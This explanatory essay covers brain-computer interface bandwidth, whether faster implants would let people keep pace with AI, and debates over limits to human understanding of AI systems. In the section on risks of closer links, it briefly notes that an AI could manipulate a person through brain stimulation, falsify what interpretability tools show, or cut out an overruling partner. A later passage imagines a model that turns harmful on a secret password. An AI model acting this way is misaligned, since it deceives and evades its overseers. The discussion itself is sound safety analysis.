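The best evidence of everyday use comes from Card and colleagues' participant, Casey, although other participants were faster. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, communicated almost two million words and kept a full-time job. With his previous device, a mouse controlled by head movements, he communicated at 6.3 words a minute. In Springer Nature Communities' *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Casey says that decoding speech was "only half of the puzzle" because, to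 work independently, he also needed a computer mouse.

Casey's accuracy of over 99% came at about 31 words a minute, not 56, on prompted sentences that he tried to say aloud. When he mouthed the words silently, which takes him less effort, he reached about 50 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy. In his own conversations, he rated 53% of sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly right.

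The website Live in the Future gives a typing speed of 110 characters a minute for a 2026 implant that decodes attempted keystrokes, which would be about 1.8 bits per second. This speed needs confirming, because the same page puts the 2017 cursor at about eight characters a minute, while Pandarinath and colleagues measured averages of up to 39.

Neuralink's cursor appears to carry about twice as much information as any of the speech implants, but a person couldn't use all of that capacity to write English. The fastest participant in 2017 scored 3.7 bits per second on the grid but typed 39 correct characters a minute, or about 0.7 bits per second of English. The computer picks the grid's squares at random, whereas English letters are easier to guess, such as the "e" that often follows "th". If P15 could pick 2.2 letters per second, the rate that a 6 × 6 grid would imply, P15 would write about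 26 words a minute, less than half of Casey's rate. Software that suggests whole words could narrow the gap.

Users can also get more done with each word by giving the words to an AI agent. Neuralink has tested a system in which a person with ALS silently says "Hey Neuralink" and describes a task, and the agent Grok carries it out on the computer. A short request can start a lot of work, but the implant still conveys only the request.

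### Two hundred bits per second from a sheep

Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for the company's rival implant, over 20 times the first rates that other companies reported. The figure comes from tests on sheep, not people. Researchers played tones to the sheep, recorded activity in the part of the brain that processes sound, and used a program to identify the tones from the recordings.

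The rate is the mutual information between the tones the researchers played and the tones the program identified, which is how much the program's answers reduce uncertainty about the original sequence. Suppose the researchers play 25 tones a second, each chosen at random from 16, so each tone carries 4 bits. If the program identifies every tone, the rate is 25 × 4 = 100 bits per second. If it only guesses, the rate is zero.

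The sheep doesn't have to choose or express anything. A person in a cursor test has to notice the marked square, steer towards it and select it, which takes time. Playing tones to a sheep therefore tests how much information the implant can pick up, but not how fast a person could communicate through it. Paradromics presents the result as an engineering benchmark and says that such tests can't replace tests with users.

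The benchmark suggests that electrodes could pick up much more information than today's users send through them, although it involved hearing in sheep rather than movement in people. Part of the limit may therefore be how fast people can choose and act.

### Writing into the brain

Cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve, have been the most successful way to send information into the brain. They have at most about two dozen electrodes, yet many deaf people can follow speech with them. Artificial vision is much cruder. The Argus II, a retinal implant, had 60 electrodes, and the sharpest vision recorded in its trial was 20/1260, which means seeing from 20 feet what a person with normal vision can see from 1,260 feet.

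A newer retinal chip, PRIMA, has 378 pixels and works with a camera on glasses. A trial published in 2025 gave it to people who had lost their central vision to a disease of the retina but whose visual system otherwise still worked. Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 could read noticeably more of an eye chart with it.

If someone's eyes or optic nerves no longer work, an implant has to stimulate the brain itself. A pulse in the visual cortex usually makes the person see a spot of light. Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported in 2021 that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could identify some letters and the edges of objects. Neuralink has not yet tried its visual implant, Blindsight, in people. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk says the engineering is ready and the company is waiting for regulators.

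For a sighted person who wants to study an AI system, a screen is far better than any of these. An ordinary screen has millions of pixels, while PRIMA has 378, about a 19-by-20 grid. If each pixel showed one number, PRIMA could display about 3% of a single GPT-3 activation at a time.

Stimulation can also produce a sense of touch. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues described a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through one set of electrodes and felt its contact with objects through another. With this feedback, his median time on a set of grasping tasks fell from about 21 seconds to 10.

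Researchers have linked two people's brains, but the message was a yes-or-no decision, which conveys at most one bit. *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* describes an earlier experiment in which two players about a mile apart had to fire a cannon at rockets and spare friendly aircraft in a computer game. The first player could see the game but had no controls, and the second had a touchpad but couldn't see the game. Electrodes on the first player's scalp picked up signals, and a computer sent them over the internet to a magnetic device that stimulated the second player's brain to convey whether to fire.

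No implant is known to have given anyone a new concept or piece of knowledge. Existing devices produce sensations of sight, sound and touch, which the person has to interpret. A cochlear implant, like a loudspeaker, can convey an idea only through words the listener already understands.

Robert Hampson and colleagues came somewhat closer in 2018. They recorded patterns in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, when people remembered images. Later stimulating the same region with patterns based on these recordings improved people's memory by roughly a third. The stimulation helped people remember images they had already seen, but didn't supply new ones.

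Implanting one of AlphaZero's chess concepts would be harder still. Engineers would have to know what pattern of brain activity amounts to having the concept, and if nobody has learned it yet, there is no brain to record. They could perhaps record a grandmaster who had learned it from puzzles, but that player's pattern would probably depend on years of other chess knowledge, which the person receiving the implant would also need.

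## Would a faster brain interface let people keep pace with AI?

Elon Musk wants Neuralink to do more than restore lost abilities. In an interview with the Chinese broadcaster CCTV on 23 September 2026, he said people communicate at a peak of about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange trillions. According to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he thinks talking to people would be like talking to a tree, even for a friendly AI. He expects any technology that speeds up human communication to improve alignment, the fit between what AI systems do and what people want. About a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Neuralink Working On Technologies That Could Alter How People Perceive And Interact*, he said Neuralink's first product, Telepathy, could eventually carry information faster than speech or typing.

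### The case for a faster channel

In Tim Urban's 2017 essay on Neuralink, Elon Musk says that people lose detail when they compress their thoughts into speech or typing, and that a direct link between brains could avoid this loss. Urban also compares living with a much more powerful AI to the way the brain already works. The limbic system, a group of older brain structures involved in emotion, works so closely with the cortex that people experience the two as one mind. With a fast enough connection, an AI might become a third layer of that mind. People in Silicon Valley call this fusion with AI "the Merge", according to Ashlee Vance's *The Merge*.

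Trent McConaghy, the entrepreneur behind the data-sharing project Ocean Protocol, wants to connect each brain to an AI co-processor because brains can't improve as fast as computer chips do. In early 2024 he argued on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 222*) that AI far beyond human ability was three to ten years away and that rivalry between China and the United States would defeat any attempt to slow it down.

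McConaghy wants a fast connection partly so that people can stay in control. AI companies already use people's ratings of answers to train language models. He suggests that with a fast link, a person's own reactions could constantly correct the co-processor, whereas a link no faster than speech might let it drift away from what the person wants. He says he thinks much faster than he can talk. He also imagines people sending one another pictures straight from the mind instead of describing them in words.

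The argument that a faster brain interface would let people keep pace with AI depends on three assumptions. The first is that people are falling behind because information gets in and out of their heads too slowly. The second is that their brains could use a faster channel. The third is that the technology will reach enough people before AI gets too far ahead.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, dispute the idea that a fast stream of thought is waiting for a better outlet. The two neuroscientists, who work at the California Institute of Technology, estimated how much information people handle per second in many different tasks. Their main example is an advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters per word and about one bit per character, the typist conveys

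2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

Differences in what a person does count as information only if they change the result. Hitting a key harder or blinking while typing adds none, because the text stays the same. Expert typists slow down sharply when they have to type random letters, which suggests that finger speed isn't the only limit on how fast they type.

The table shows Zheng and Meister's figures for this and other activities.

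| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing responses to signals in a laboratory | About 5 |
| Playing Tetris at expert level | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Laboratory movement tasks, best performance | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
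| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second is in the same range as the best laboratory movement tasks.

One attempt to measure perception without movement uses blindfolded Rubik's cube solving. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so it takes about 65 bits to identify one. A record-breaking solver looked at the cube for roughly 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, a rate of about 11.8 bits per second. Blindfolded solvers tend to spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it. If slow hands were the main obstacle, looking should take much less time than turning.

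Solvers also have to memorise what they see, which may slow them down. Zheng and Meister therefore looked at a card-memory contest, in which competitors had to remember the order of the pack for five minutes before recalling it. The 2018 record holder still took in 17.7 bits per second. This shows that a longer wait doesn't lower the rate by much, but the contest didn't test how quickly people could take in information they didn't have to remember.

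The highest figures in the table need to be interpreted with care. Listening and speaking involve the same words, yet listening is listed at 13 bits per second and speaking at 39. The speaking rate is based on how predictable each syllable is from the one before it. The listening rate uses an estimate of one bit per character, which also allows for longer patterns, such as grammar and meaning, that make the next word easier to guess. The figure for recognising objects comes from bursts of only half a second. The reading rate of 45 bits per second, more than four times the rate for typing, is harder to discount.

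Ten bits per second is a rough average. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the usual range as about 5 to 20. Musk's figure of 100 is ten times higher than Zheng and Meister's, but both are tiny compared with a trillion. They disagree mainly about the cause. Musk blames the mouth and hands, while Zheng and Meister think the brain itself is slow.

### A billion bits per second at the senses

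The senses take in far more than people can use. Zheng and Meister estimate that each of the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, which adds up to 1.6 billion. The retina compresses this before sending it on. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and if each one fires 50 times a second at two bits per spike, it can carry

1,000,000 × 50 × 2 = 100 million bits per second.

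*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate for the optic nerve, about 10 million, which is still a million times the typist's output. Healthy people can therefore already receive information from a computer very quickly through their eyes, and most of that information never affects what they say or do.

Many people find this hard to believe because they seem to see a whole scene in sharp detail. They can make out very little beyond the centre of their gaze, but the scene feels complete because they can look at any part of it at any time. Zheng and Meister think the same happens with thoughts. At 10 bits per second, a person could have any one of about 1,000 different thoughts in the next second, and so feels as if they have them all at once. They call this "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer at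 about 10 bits per second through a Neuralink implant, and say that he "could just use a telephone".

If they are right, McConaghy's sense that he thinks faster than he talks is weak evidence for a hidden stream of thought, because people would feel that way whether or not they had one.

Zheng and Meister's argument has a gap, because nobody knows why thought is so slow. People at a party can follow only one conversation, and chess grandmasters examine possible moves one line at a time. Yet Zheng and Meister point out that a simulated decision-making circuit needed only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. They can't explain why the brain doesn't run many of them side by side. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could overcome the limit, but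 he doesn't know its cause either.

No one yet knows why people can't pursue several lines of thought at once, so we can't rule out a future implant that would let them. But that would require changing how the brain works, and a faster connection might not be enough.

### Movement and experience

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that Zheng and Meister measured only part of what the brain does. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, the two neuroscientists accept that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought, but not to the unconscious control of movement. They argue that this control uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information people process.

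The implant maker Paradromics puts a number on movement in Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*. It counts 14 major groups of joints, gives each one ten possible positions, and checks them ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 = 465 bits per second.

This calculation treats every joint as if it could jump to any position at any moment, regardless of the others. If each joint could only stay put or move one position either way every tenth of a second, the total would fall to 14 × log₂ 3 × 10, or about 222 bits per second. Accounting for joints that move together, as a knee and an ankle do in walking, would lower it further. The true rate could still be well above 10 bits per second.

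Paradromics sells implants with high data rates, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its argument about patients is a good one. Zheng and Meister suggest that many paralysed people could manage with spoken commands. Paradromics replies that people also want to feel that they are moving and acting for themselves. It imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball to the left when a cat appears on a screen and to the right when a dog appears. Each choice conveys one bit. A paralysed player could convey the same bit by saying "left" and having a robotic arm throw the ball, but would miss most of the fun.

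Paradromics accepts that conscious decisions may be limited to around 10 bits per second, and understanding an AI system depends on this kind of deliberate thought. A skilled user might learn to adjust dozens of settings at once, much as a pianist controls fingers and pedals together, but would still have to decide what result to aim for. The extra capacity is therefore a good reason to build better prostheses, but it gives little reason to expect that people will follow a machine's reasoning more easily.

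### What a person can confirm

Some of the confusion comes from using "bandwidth" for different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes between the signals a device can record, the brain states software can recognise in them, and what the person selects and confirms. More electrodes increase the amount recorded and often help the software make fewer mistakes, but they don't necessarily increase how much the person wants to say.

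A decoder might detect that someone is preparing the word "yes". But the person may also be considering "no", reading the word silently, or about to decide not to answer. Software that sent every detectable word would transmit more bits, including many words the person never meant to send. Jiang therefore thinks a decoded word counts as communication only once the person recognises it and accepts it as their own.

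Suppose a future system drafts 1,000 words a minute from someone's brain activity. Xie and Alanwar give the average reading speed for non-fiction as 238 words a minute. If the person reads every word before approving it, the system can send at most 238 words a minute, about one and a half times the speed of conversation. To go faster, the person would have to approve text without reading it, and most of the extra speed would then come from the software. Prediction can still save effort, especially when a system guesses the rest of a sentence correctly.

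Jiang expects brain interfaces to bring large early gains for people whose injuries block the normal route from brain to muscle, then smaller gains as the main limit becomes how fast people form intentions. All the measurements so far come from people using their natural bodies, so Jiang leaves open whether the brain forms plans faster than those measurements show. But Jiang doubts that brains, which evolved to control bodies, would have developed intentions that change thousands of times faster than any body could act on them.

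People can give useful instructions even at a low data rate. Ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024, and a short sentence can draw on a great deal of knowledge that the speaker and listener share. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues in a comment under the LessWrong post *We have to Upgrade* that an advanced AI trying to help would understand what people meant from ordinary speech, and that the bottleneck seems to be how fast people think. A person can choose well enough if someone describes the options clearly. Judging whether the descriptions are honest and complete is much harder, and an implant that sends the answer faster doesn't help with that.

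### Loading knowledge into a brain

The bolder hope is that an implant could put knowledge directly into a person's head. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that screens already deliver information from the internet to the brain, and that the visual system is good at absorbing written words. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new information to a person's existing beliefs and skills in the right way, and scientists are far from knowing what "data format" the brain uses for them.

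Uploading a physical skill could be hard because a pattern of brain activity copied from one pianist to another would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. Jiang thinks that stimulation might speed up practice but couldn't replace it, because learning changes how the brain, body and surroundings work together. Jiang doesn't extend this argument to facts and abstract ideas, which are what someone studying an AI system would need. Uploading those may be less hopeless because they don't depend on a particular body, but the unknown format would still be a problem.

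A faster interface would let a person read a neural network's weights sooner, but it would not by itself tell them what the network does. A network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, would take up 16 trillion bits. At 45 bits per second, the fastest reading speed in Zheng and Meister's table, a person who never slept would need about 11,000 years to read them all. At a billion bits per second, they would need less than five hours.

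The reader also wouldn't remember much of the network's weights. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, while the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. Even a perfect memory wouldn't solve the problem. The computer that runs the network already stores every weight without error, yet researchers with full access to the weights of open models still spend hours working out how one produced a single word.

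An explanation would be far smaller. A 300-page book has around 90,000 words, which takes a little over six hours to read at 238 words a minute. If a book of that length let readers predict what the network would do, they could read it without an implant, but nobody has written one.

The neurologist Mijail Serruya, who blogs as mdserruya, makes a similar point in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* by comparing people with bonobos. The two species have similar eyes, ears and hands, so information enters and leaves their brains at similar rates, but only people can do mathematics. Serruya attributes the difference to how the brain is organised, and concludes that a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink would still be a bonobo. The comparison is loose, since bonobos have much less control over their voices than people do. It does show that a fast channel isn't enough, though people, whose brains are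 already suited to abstract thought, might still gain something from a faster one.

McConaghy could reply that he wants to add a processor as well as a channel. As one way to do this, the LessWrong post *research direction be the agi you want to see in the world* suggests connecting electrodes to an artificial neural network and training it to predict brain activity and write it back. The network would learn the brain's format from examples, so nobody would have to work it out in advance. The post calls the idea highly speculative and says its authors aren't neuroscientists.

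Even if this worked, the person would rely on an artificial network as part of their own thinking, and might understand its conclusions no better than they understand a chatbot's. An answer that feels like one's own idea may even be harder to question than one on a screen.

### The race between implants and AI

Supporters of augmentation often doubt that it will arrive in time. *We have to Upgrade* (2023) argues that people will have a good future only if they become superintelligent themselves. It estimates that the technology is about 15 years away and that people will lose control of AI in about six, though both numbers are personal guesses with wide margins. Because of this nine-year gap, it calls for more work on brain-computer interfaces and for anything that would help people stay in control for longer.

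Several readers thought that even 15 years was too hopeful. One said that even if researchers already had a method that reliably made chimpanzees much cleverer, they would probably still need 15 years to adapt it and complete ethical reviews and human trials. Another had begun a doctorate in neuroscience to work on enhancing human intelligence, but left after deciding that substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away. Part of the reason was that medical research is set up to cure diseases and puts many obstacles in the way of improving healthy people.

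McConaghy's plan also needs at least millions of people to use implants or similar devices, because a handful of enhanced individuals wouldn't keep humanity as a whole competitive. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026. To reach one million by early 2034, the end of his three-to-ten-year range, that number would have to double about every six months for eight years. Nearly all the new users would be healthy people, and no company yet has permission to sell them such an implant.

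He suggests that companies could start with devices that need no surgery, such as headsets for sending silent messages, and move gradually to implants as customers demand better performance. This would make approval much easier at first. But such a device would have to be several times better than a phone at something people care about, and the headsets and headbands tested so far are much slower than a mouse.

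Even if a good implant arrived in time, it would provide only a fixed advantage, niplav argues in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. If an implant makes a supervisor twice as fast, the benefit disappears when the AI becomes twice as fast. An AI that doubled its speed every six months would cancel out even a tenfold improvement in about 20 months. Faster supervision also helps only if people already know how to supervise. They can already use a keyboard to rate answers, inspect a network's workings and stop a program, and niplav sees no new method that an implant would add.

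In the same comment under *We have to Upgrade*, Shulman estimates that enhancement would let people keep up with advanced AI for no more than "a few weeks or months". He expects research to keep improving AI systems while the human brain stays much the same. If the two worked together, the AI would do more and more of the work, until the combination was effectively an AI system. Shulman gives no calculation, and his estimate depends on AI research moving very quickly once machines can do most of it. If progress were slower, enhanced people could keep up for longer, even though their brains still wouldn't improve.

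Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented people to cyborg horses. Someone might eventually build one as fast as a racing car, but nobody could have done it in 1908, in time to compete with the Model T. They also worry that brain research could speed up AI, because if scientists partly understood how the brain stores thoughts, AI developers might apply the idea before doctors could.

Closer links would bring dangers too. niplav notes that an AI which could write signals into a person's brain might be able to manipulate that person directly, and that people have had no chance to evolve defences against attacks on their neurons. A device that only reads signals would avoid this risk. But an AI might also change its own workings so that the tools people used to inspect it showed something misleading. And if an AI had different aims from its human partner, it would have a reason to cut the partner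 out, because the partner could overrule its plans.

Urban's comparison with the limbic system doesn't remove this worry. As niplav objects, the limbic system isn't a planner that has separate goals and is more intelligent than the cortex. Their peaceful coexistence is therefore little evidence about whether a person could share a mind with an AI that is such a planner.

### Better decisions without keeping pace

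Augmentation could still be useful if it helped people briefly at the right moment. Shulman thinks it would mainly help by improving early decisions, such as how to align the first very capable AI systems. If those systems were trustworthy, people wouldn't have to remain competitive afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares think trying to keep up with AI is doomed, but they also support efforts to make people more intelligent, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger.

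The advantages that niplav lists are mostly of this kind. Implants might help scientists understand the brain and perhaps eventually emulate one on a computer. Someone with a faster link might also follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and notice anything suspicious. After weighing these points, niplav rated research on brain-computer interfaces about one and a half times as valuable for alignment as they had before, but still preferred work on interpreting neural networks. One reason is that implants would be just as useful to people trying to make AI more powerful as to people trying to make it safe.

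Shulman suggests that if the leaders of the United States and China signed a treaty on AI, a brain-reading device might let each confirm that the other was telling the truth. This use would not require making anyone more intelligent, but the device would have to reliably distinguish a sincere commitment from a passing thought, which is difficult with today's decoders.

There is little evidence so far that an implant can make a healthy adult reason better. The memory stimulation that Hampson and colleagues tested improved recall, a much narrower ability than designing a safer AI requires. Shulman also notes that much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development, so a device implanted in an adult may come too late to make a large difference. The argument for better early decisions is therefore an argument for human enhancement in general, including methods unrelated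 to bandwidth.

People can also narrow the gap by slowing the AI down. Zheng and Meister mention that StarCraft tournaments let AI programs play against people only if the programs act no faster than a person can. A company could similarly make an AI agent stop for approval before important steps. The work would take longer, but the person approving each step would have time to ask questions, though they would still need to understand what they were approving.

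## Is there a limit in principle to what humans can understand?

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether there are ideas that people couldn't grasp at any speed. If there are, a faster brain interface wouldn't help with them, and neither would the other aids. The dispute is about limits in principle, which would remain however much time, paper and help a person had. A limit that more time would remove is only practical, though it can matter just as much to someone with a deadline.

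### The case that advanced AI is incomprehensible

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy argues that people will never fully understand some decisions of very capable AI systems. He calls a system unexplainable if some of its decisions have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if, for some of its decisions, no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

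He illustrates the problem with a lender's neural network that weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred, with the network's weights, is no use to the applicant. One that names only the top two leaves out the other 98. Suppose that approval takes 50 points, that the top two facts supply a total of 27, and that the others supply 0.3 each, or about 29 in total. The applicant is approved with about 56 points, but would have been refused on the top two facts alone.

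But the lender could truthfully say that about half the points came from two facts and the rest from many small ones. That statement is incomplete but accurate. Yampolskiy asks for complete understanding of a perfect explanation, which excludes most of what people ordinarily call understanding, such as a driver's knowledge of brakes. He would probably accept this, since he sees "a huge difference" between understanding something and almost understanding it. Whether the difference matters depends on what the reader would have learned from the missing part.

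Yampolskiy has also argued that a human mind can never fully understand some possible minds, because it has finitely many states and they have far more. The same reasoning would imply that people can't fully understand an odometer with 100 billion digits, which would have more states than a brain whose 86 billion or so neurons were each simply on or off. But a child can say what the odometer will show after the next mile, because one rule covers all its states.

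### Weaker machines and richer languages

In another argument, Yampolskiy compares people with simple computing machines. Computer scientists rank such machines by the languages they can recognise, where a language is a set of strings. One language contains every string made of some number of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing brackets. A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, can't recognise this language.

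Suppose the automaton has eight states. It may have read anywhere from zero to eight opening brackets, which makes nine possibilities, so at least two of them must leave it in the same state. If those are three and seven, it will respond identically to whatever comes next, so it can't accept three closing brackets after three opening ones and reject them after seven. A machine that can also store marks solves the problem by adding one for each opening bracket and taking one away for each closing bracket. Still more powerful machines recognise languages that this one can't. Yampolskiy suggests that people are to a superintelligent system what the weaker machines are to the stronger ones.

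The analogy fails if the person has a pencil and paper. Alan Turing based his 1936 model of a computer on a person calculating on paper, and with enough paper and time a person can carry out any computation that a computer can. Yampolskiy grants this, but says that people would fail "in practice", even if they belong to the same class of machine "given infinite time". So the analogy supports a limit of time and memory, but gives no reason to believe in a deeper one.

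In practice, nobody could work through a large model's computation by hand. GPT-3 uses each of its 175 billion weights about once per token, so a person doing one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need about 5,500 years to work out a single token. After following every step, they might still have no idea why the network produced that token. With unlimited paper and time, people could check any computation, but that alone wouldn't let them understand it.

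### From unprovable statements to unexplainable decisions

Yampolskiy also uses mathematics to look for a strict limit. He treats an ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. He then matches decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs. Kurt Gödel showed in his first incompleteness theorem, roughly, that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy concludes that some AI decisions must be impossible to explain, but adds that his matching may not preserve what the decisions are about.

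The argument fails because of that caveat. Any decision a program has made is the result of a finite calculation, and the record of that calculation proves that this program gives this output for this input. The unprovable statements in Gödel's theorem are about infinitely many cases, such as "this program will never stop, however long it runs". The theorem could therefore rule out a guarantee about everything a system will ever do, which people would like to have, but it doesn't stop anyone explaining a particular decision. An AI system that reasoned from the same axioms as people couldn't prove those statements either.

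### Concepts that a mind cannot form

A limit on people in particular would have to come from the way human minds form ideas. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls such a limit cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is closed to any property or theory that its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp. For example, monkeys can presumably never grasp what an electron is, though electrons are real.

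McGinn also imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never understand the physical world, though it might still notice that something needed explaining. He thinks people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. He wasn't writing about AI, but if he is right about minds in general, an AI system might have a machine-only concept that no set of examples could teach to a person.

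Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. People may be unable to find the true theory of something, or they may have the theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. For example, physicists can use quantum mechanics to describe particles very accurately, yet the idea that a particle can be in two places at once still bewilders them. McGinn's evidence is mostly that people are bewildered, which at best shows that they lack an intuitive grasp. Vlerick and Boudry add that refuting his argument doesn't prove that humans can understand everything.

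*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) illustrates the same distinction with the four-dimensional hypercube. Nobody can picture one as easily as a cube, but mathematicians know that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces. They can also work out that adding a fifth dimension would double the number of corners to 32. If understanding means being able to answer what-if questions, they understand the hypercube without being able to picture it.

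This helps the optimists only when the theory is in a form people can work with. For example, the weights of an open language model are a perfectly accurate description of it, but someone who downloads them can answer hardly any what-if questions about the model without running it.

Boudry and colleagues also object that pessimists consider a single, unaided brain. People detect ultraviolet light with instruments and model the climate with mathematics and computers, though they could do neither without such aids. Because people can combine these aids in endless ways, Boudry and colleagues challenge the pessimists to show that no combination would bring a solution closer. They expect any limit to feel like a gradual slowdown, with each discovery harder to make than the last, and doubt that science will stop abruptly.

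No pessimist could meet that challenge, since nobody can list every future aid. The challenge is also too easy for optimists if any aid counts. Suppose an AI system answers every question people ask about another AI system. The people and their assistant together can then explain everything, even if the people themselves understand nothing. An aid extends human understanding only if a person ends up able to answer some of the questions themselves.

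### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view to McGinn's in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. According to the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he claims that people are universal explainers, meaning they can explain anything that can be explained. He expects an AI to be one too, so it would differ from people in speed and memory but not in kind.

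The claim draws on an analogy with computers. Given enough memory, one general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, and Deutsch thinks minds that can create explanations are universal in a similar way. The analogy is again weak because carrying out steps is different from knowing what they are for. One contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* remembers knowing enough arithmetic in kindergarten to have learned the symbol-shuffling of Boolean logic, whose operations can be combined to build any computation. But the child wouldn't have known why anyone would do these operations, and couldn't have worked them out again after forgetting them.

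The successes of science can't settle the question either, because if there were an idea that no person could have, nobody could produce it as a counterexample.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) turn the optimistic view into a conjecture about neural networks. They call a concept alien if a model uses it and nobody can effectively translate it into human terms, even with effort and good explanations. Their "no alien concepts" conjecture is that AI systems based on neural networks have few or no alien concepts vital to their behaviour.

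They also state it as a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, about intelligences in the same "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for others to define. Under the strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence, given enough time and aids such as memory devices and concise explanations. Under the weak form, people can understand most of it, which might mean, for example, a large share of the variation in the model's behaviour.

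The weak form is easier to believe but would be less reassuring. Suppose a model behaves well on 999,999 prompts in a million and does something harmful on the one that contains a secret password. An explanation that ignored the password would be right 99.9999% of the time but would miss the harmful case.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that either form is true. They argue that researchers who study the insides of networks need to assume at least the weak form, since otherwise much of what they are looking for doesn't exist. Grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's concepts, which is modest evidence for the weak form. But the researchers who ran that experiment had already discarded any concept they couldn't teach to a weaker network, so it provides little evidence about the concepts most likely to be alien to humans.

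Even the strong form assumes "sufficient time", but a person's time is limited. Someone who read 238 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2 billion words in 50 years. A longer explanation could be correct and clear on every page, and still be too long for any one person to finish.

A shorter explanation could still be too interconnected for people to understand. A text of 100,000 pages takes about nine months to read at the same rate. If every page made sense only in light of all the others, a reader with good notes could check each page and never see how they fit together. No one knows whether any important idea has this form, but the experiments on interacting variables suggest that people would struggle with far fewer than 100,000 such pages.

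### The shortest possible description

Mathematicians measure how long a description of a string of bits must be by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints the string. A million zeros and the first million binary digits of π both have low complexity, because short programs can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record itself.

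Most strings are like the coin tosses, as a simple count proves. Suppose we want to shorten strings of n bits by ten bits or more. The programs that could do this have at most n − 10 bits, and there are

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1

of them. Each prints at most one string. There are 2ⁿ strings, so the share that anyone can shorten by this much is less than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ ÷ 2ⁿ, or 1 in 512. With 20-bit strings, for instance, there are 2,047 short enough programs for 1,048,576 strings. Greater savings are much rarer still. Fewer than 1 string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits.

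Yampolskiy uses a count of this kind. One can encode the data and the model behind any decision as a whole number, and some numbers have no shorter description. A system could make only decisions known to be explainable, but he advises against this because the system would sometimes have to pass over the best decision. People might accept this restriction in some cases. For example, a bank might prefer a slightly less accurate lending model that it could defend in court.

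The main reply is that a trained network isn't a string picked at random, so the fact that incompressible strings are very common gives no reason to think that training produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a model handles new cases well only to the extent that it has captured regularities in its training data, and regularities make a shorter description possible. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of a pendulum's position at each moment.

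Kolmogorov complexity sets a minimum length for a perfect description, but a short description may still be unreadable or explain nothing. AlphaZero trained without human games, so the rules of chess, the training program and the initial random numbers would be enough to regenerate every weight in its network, if the training ran in exactly the same order. Those three things would fit in a book, but nobody who read it would learn why AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 before retreating it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but no easier to understand.

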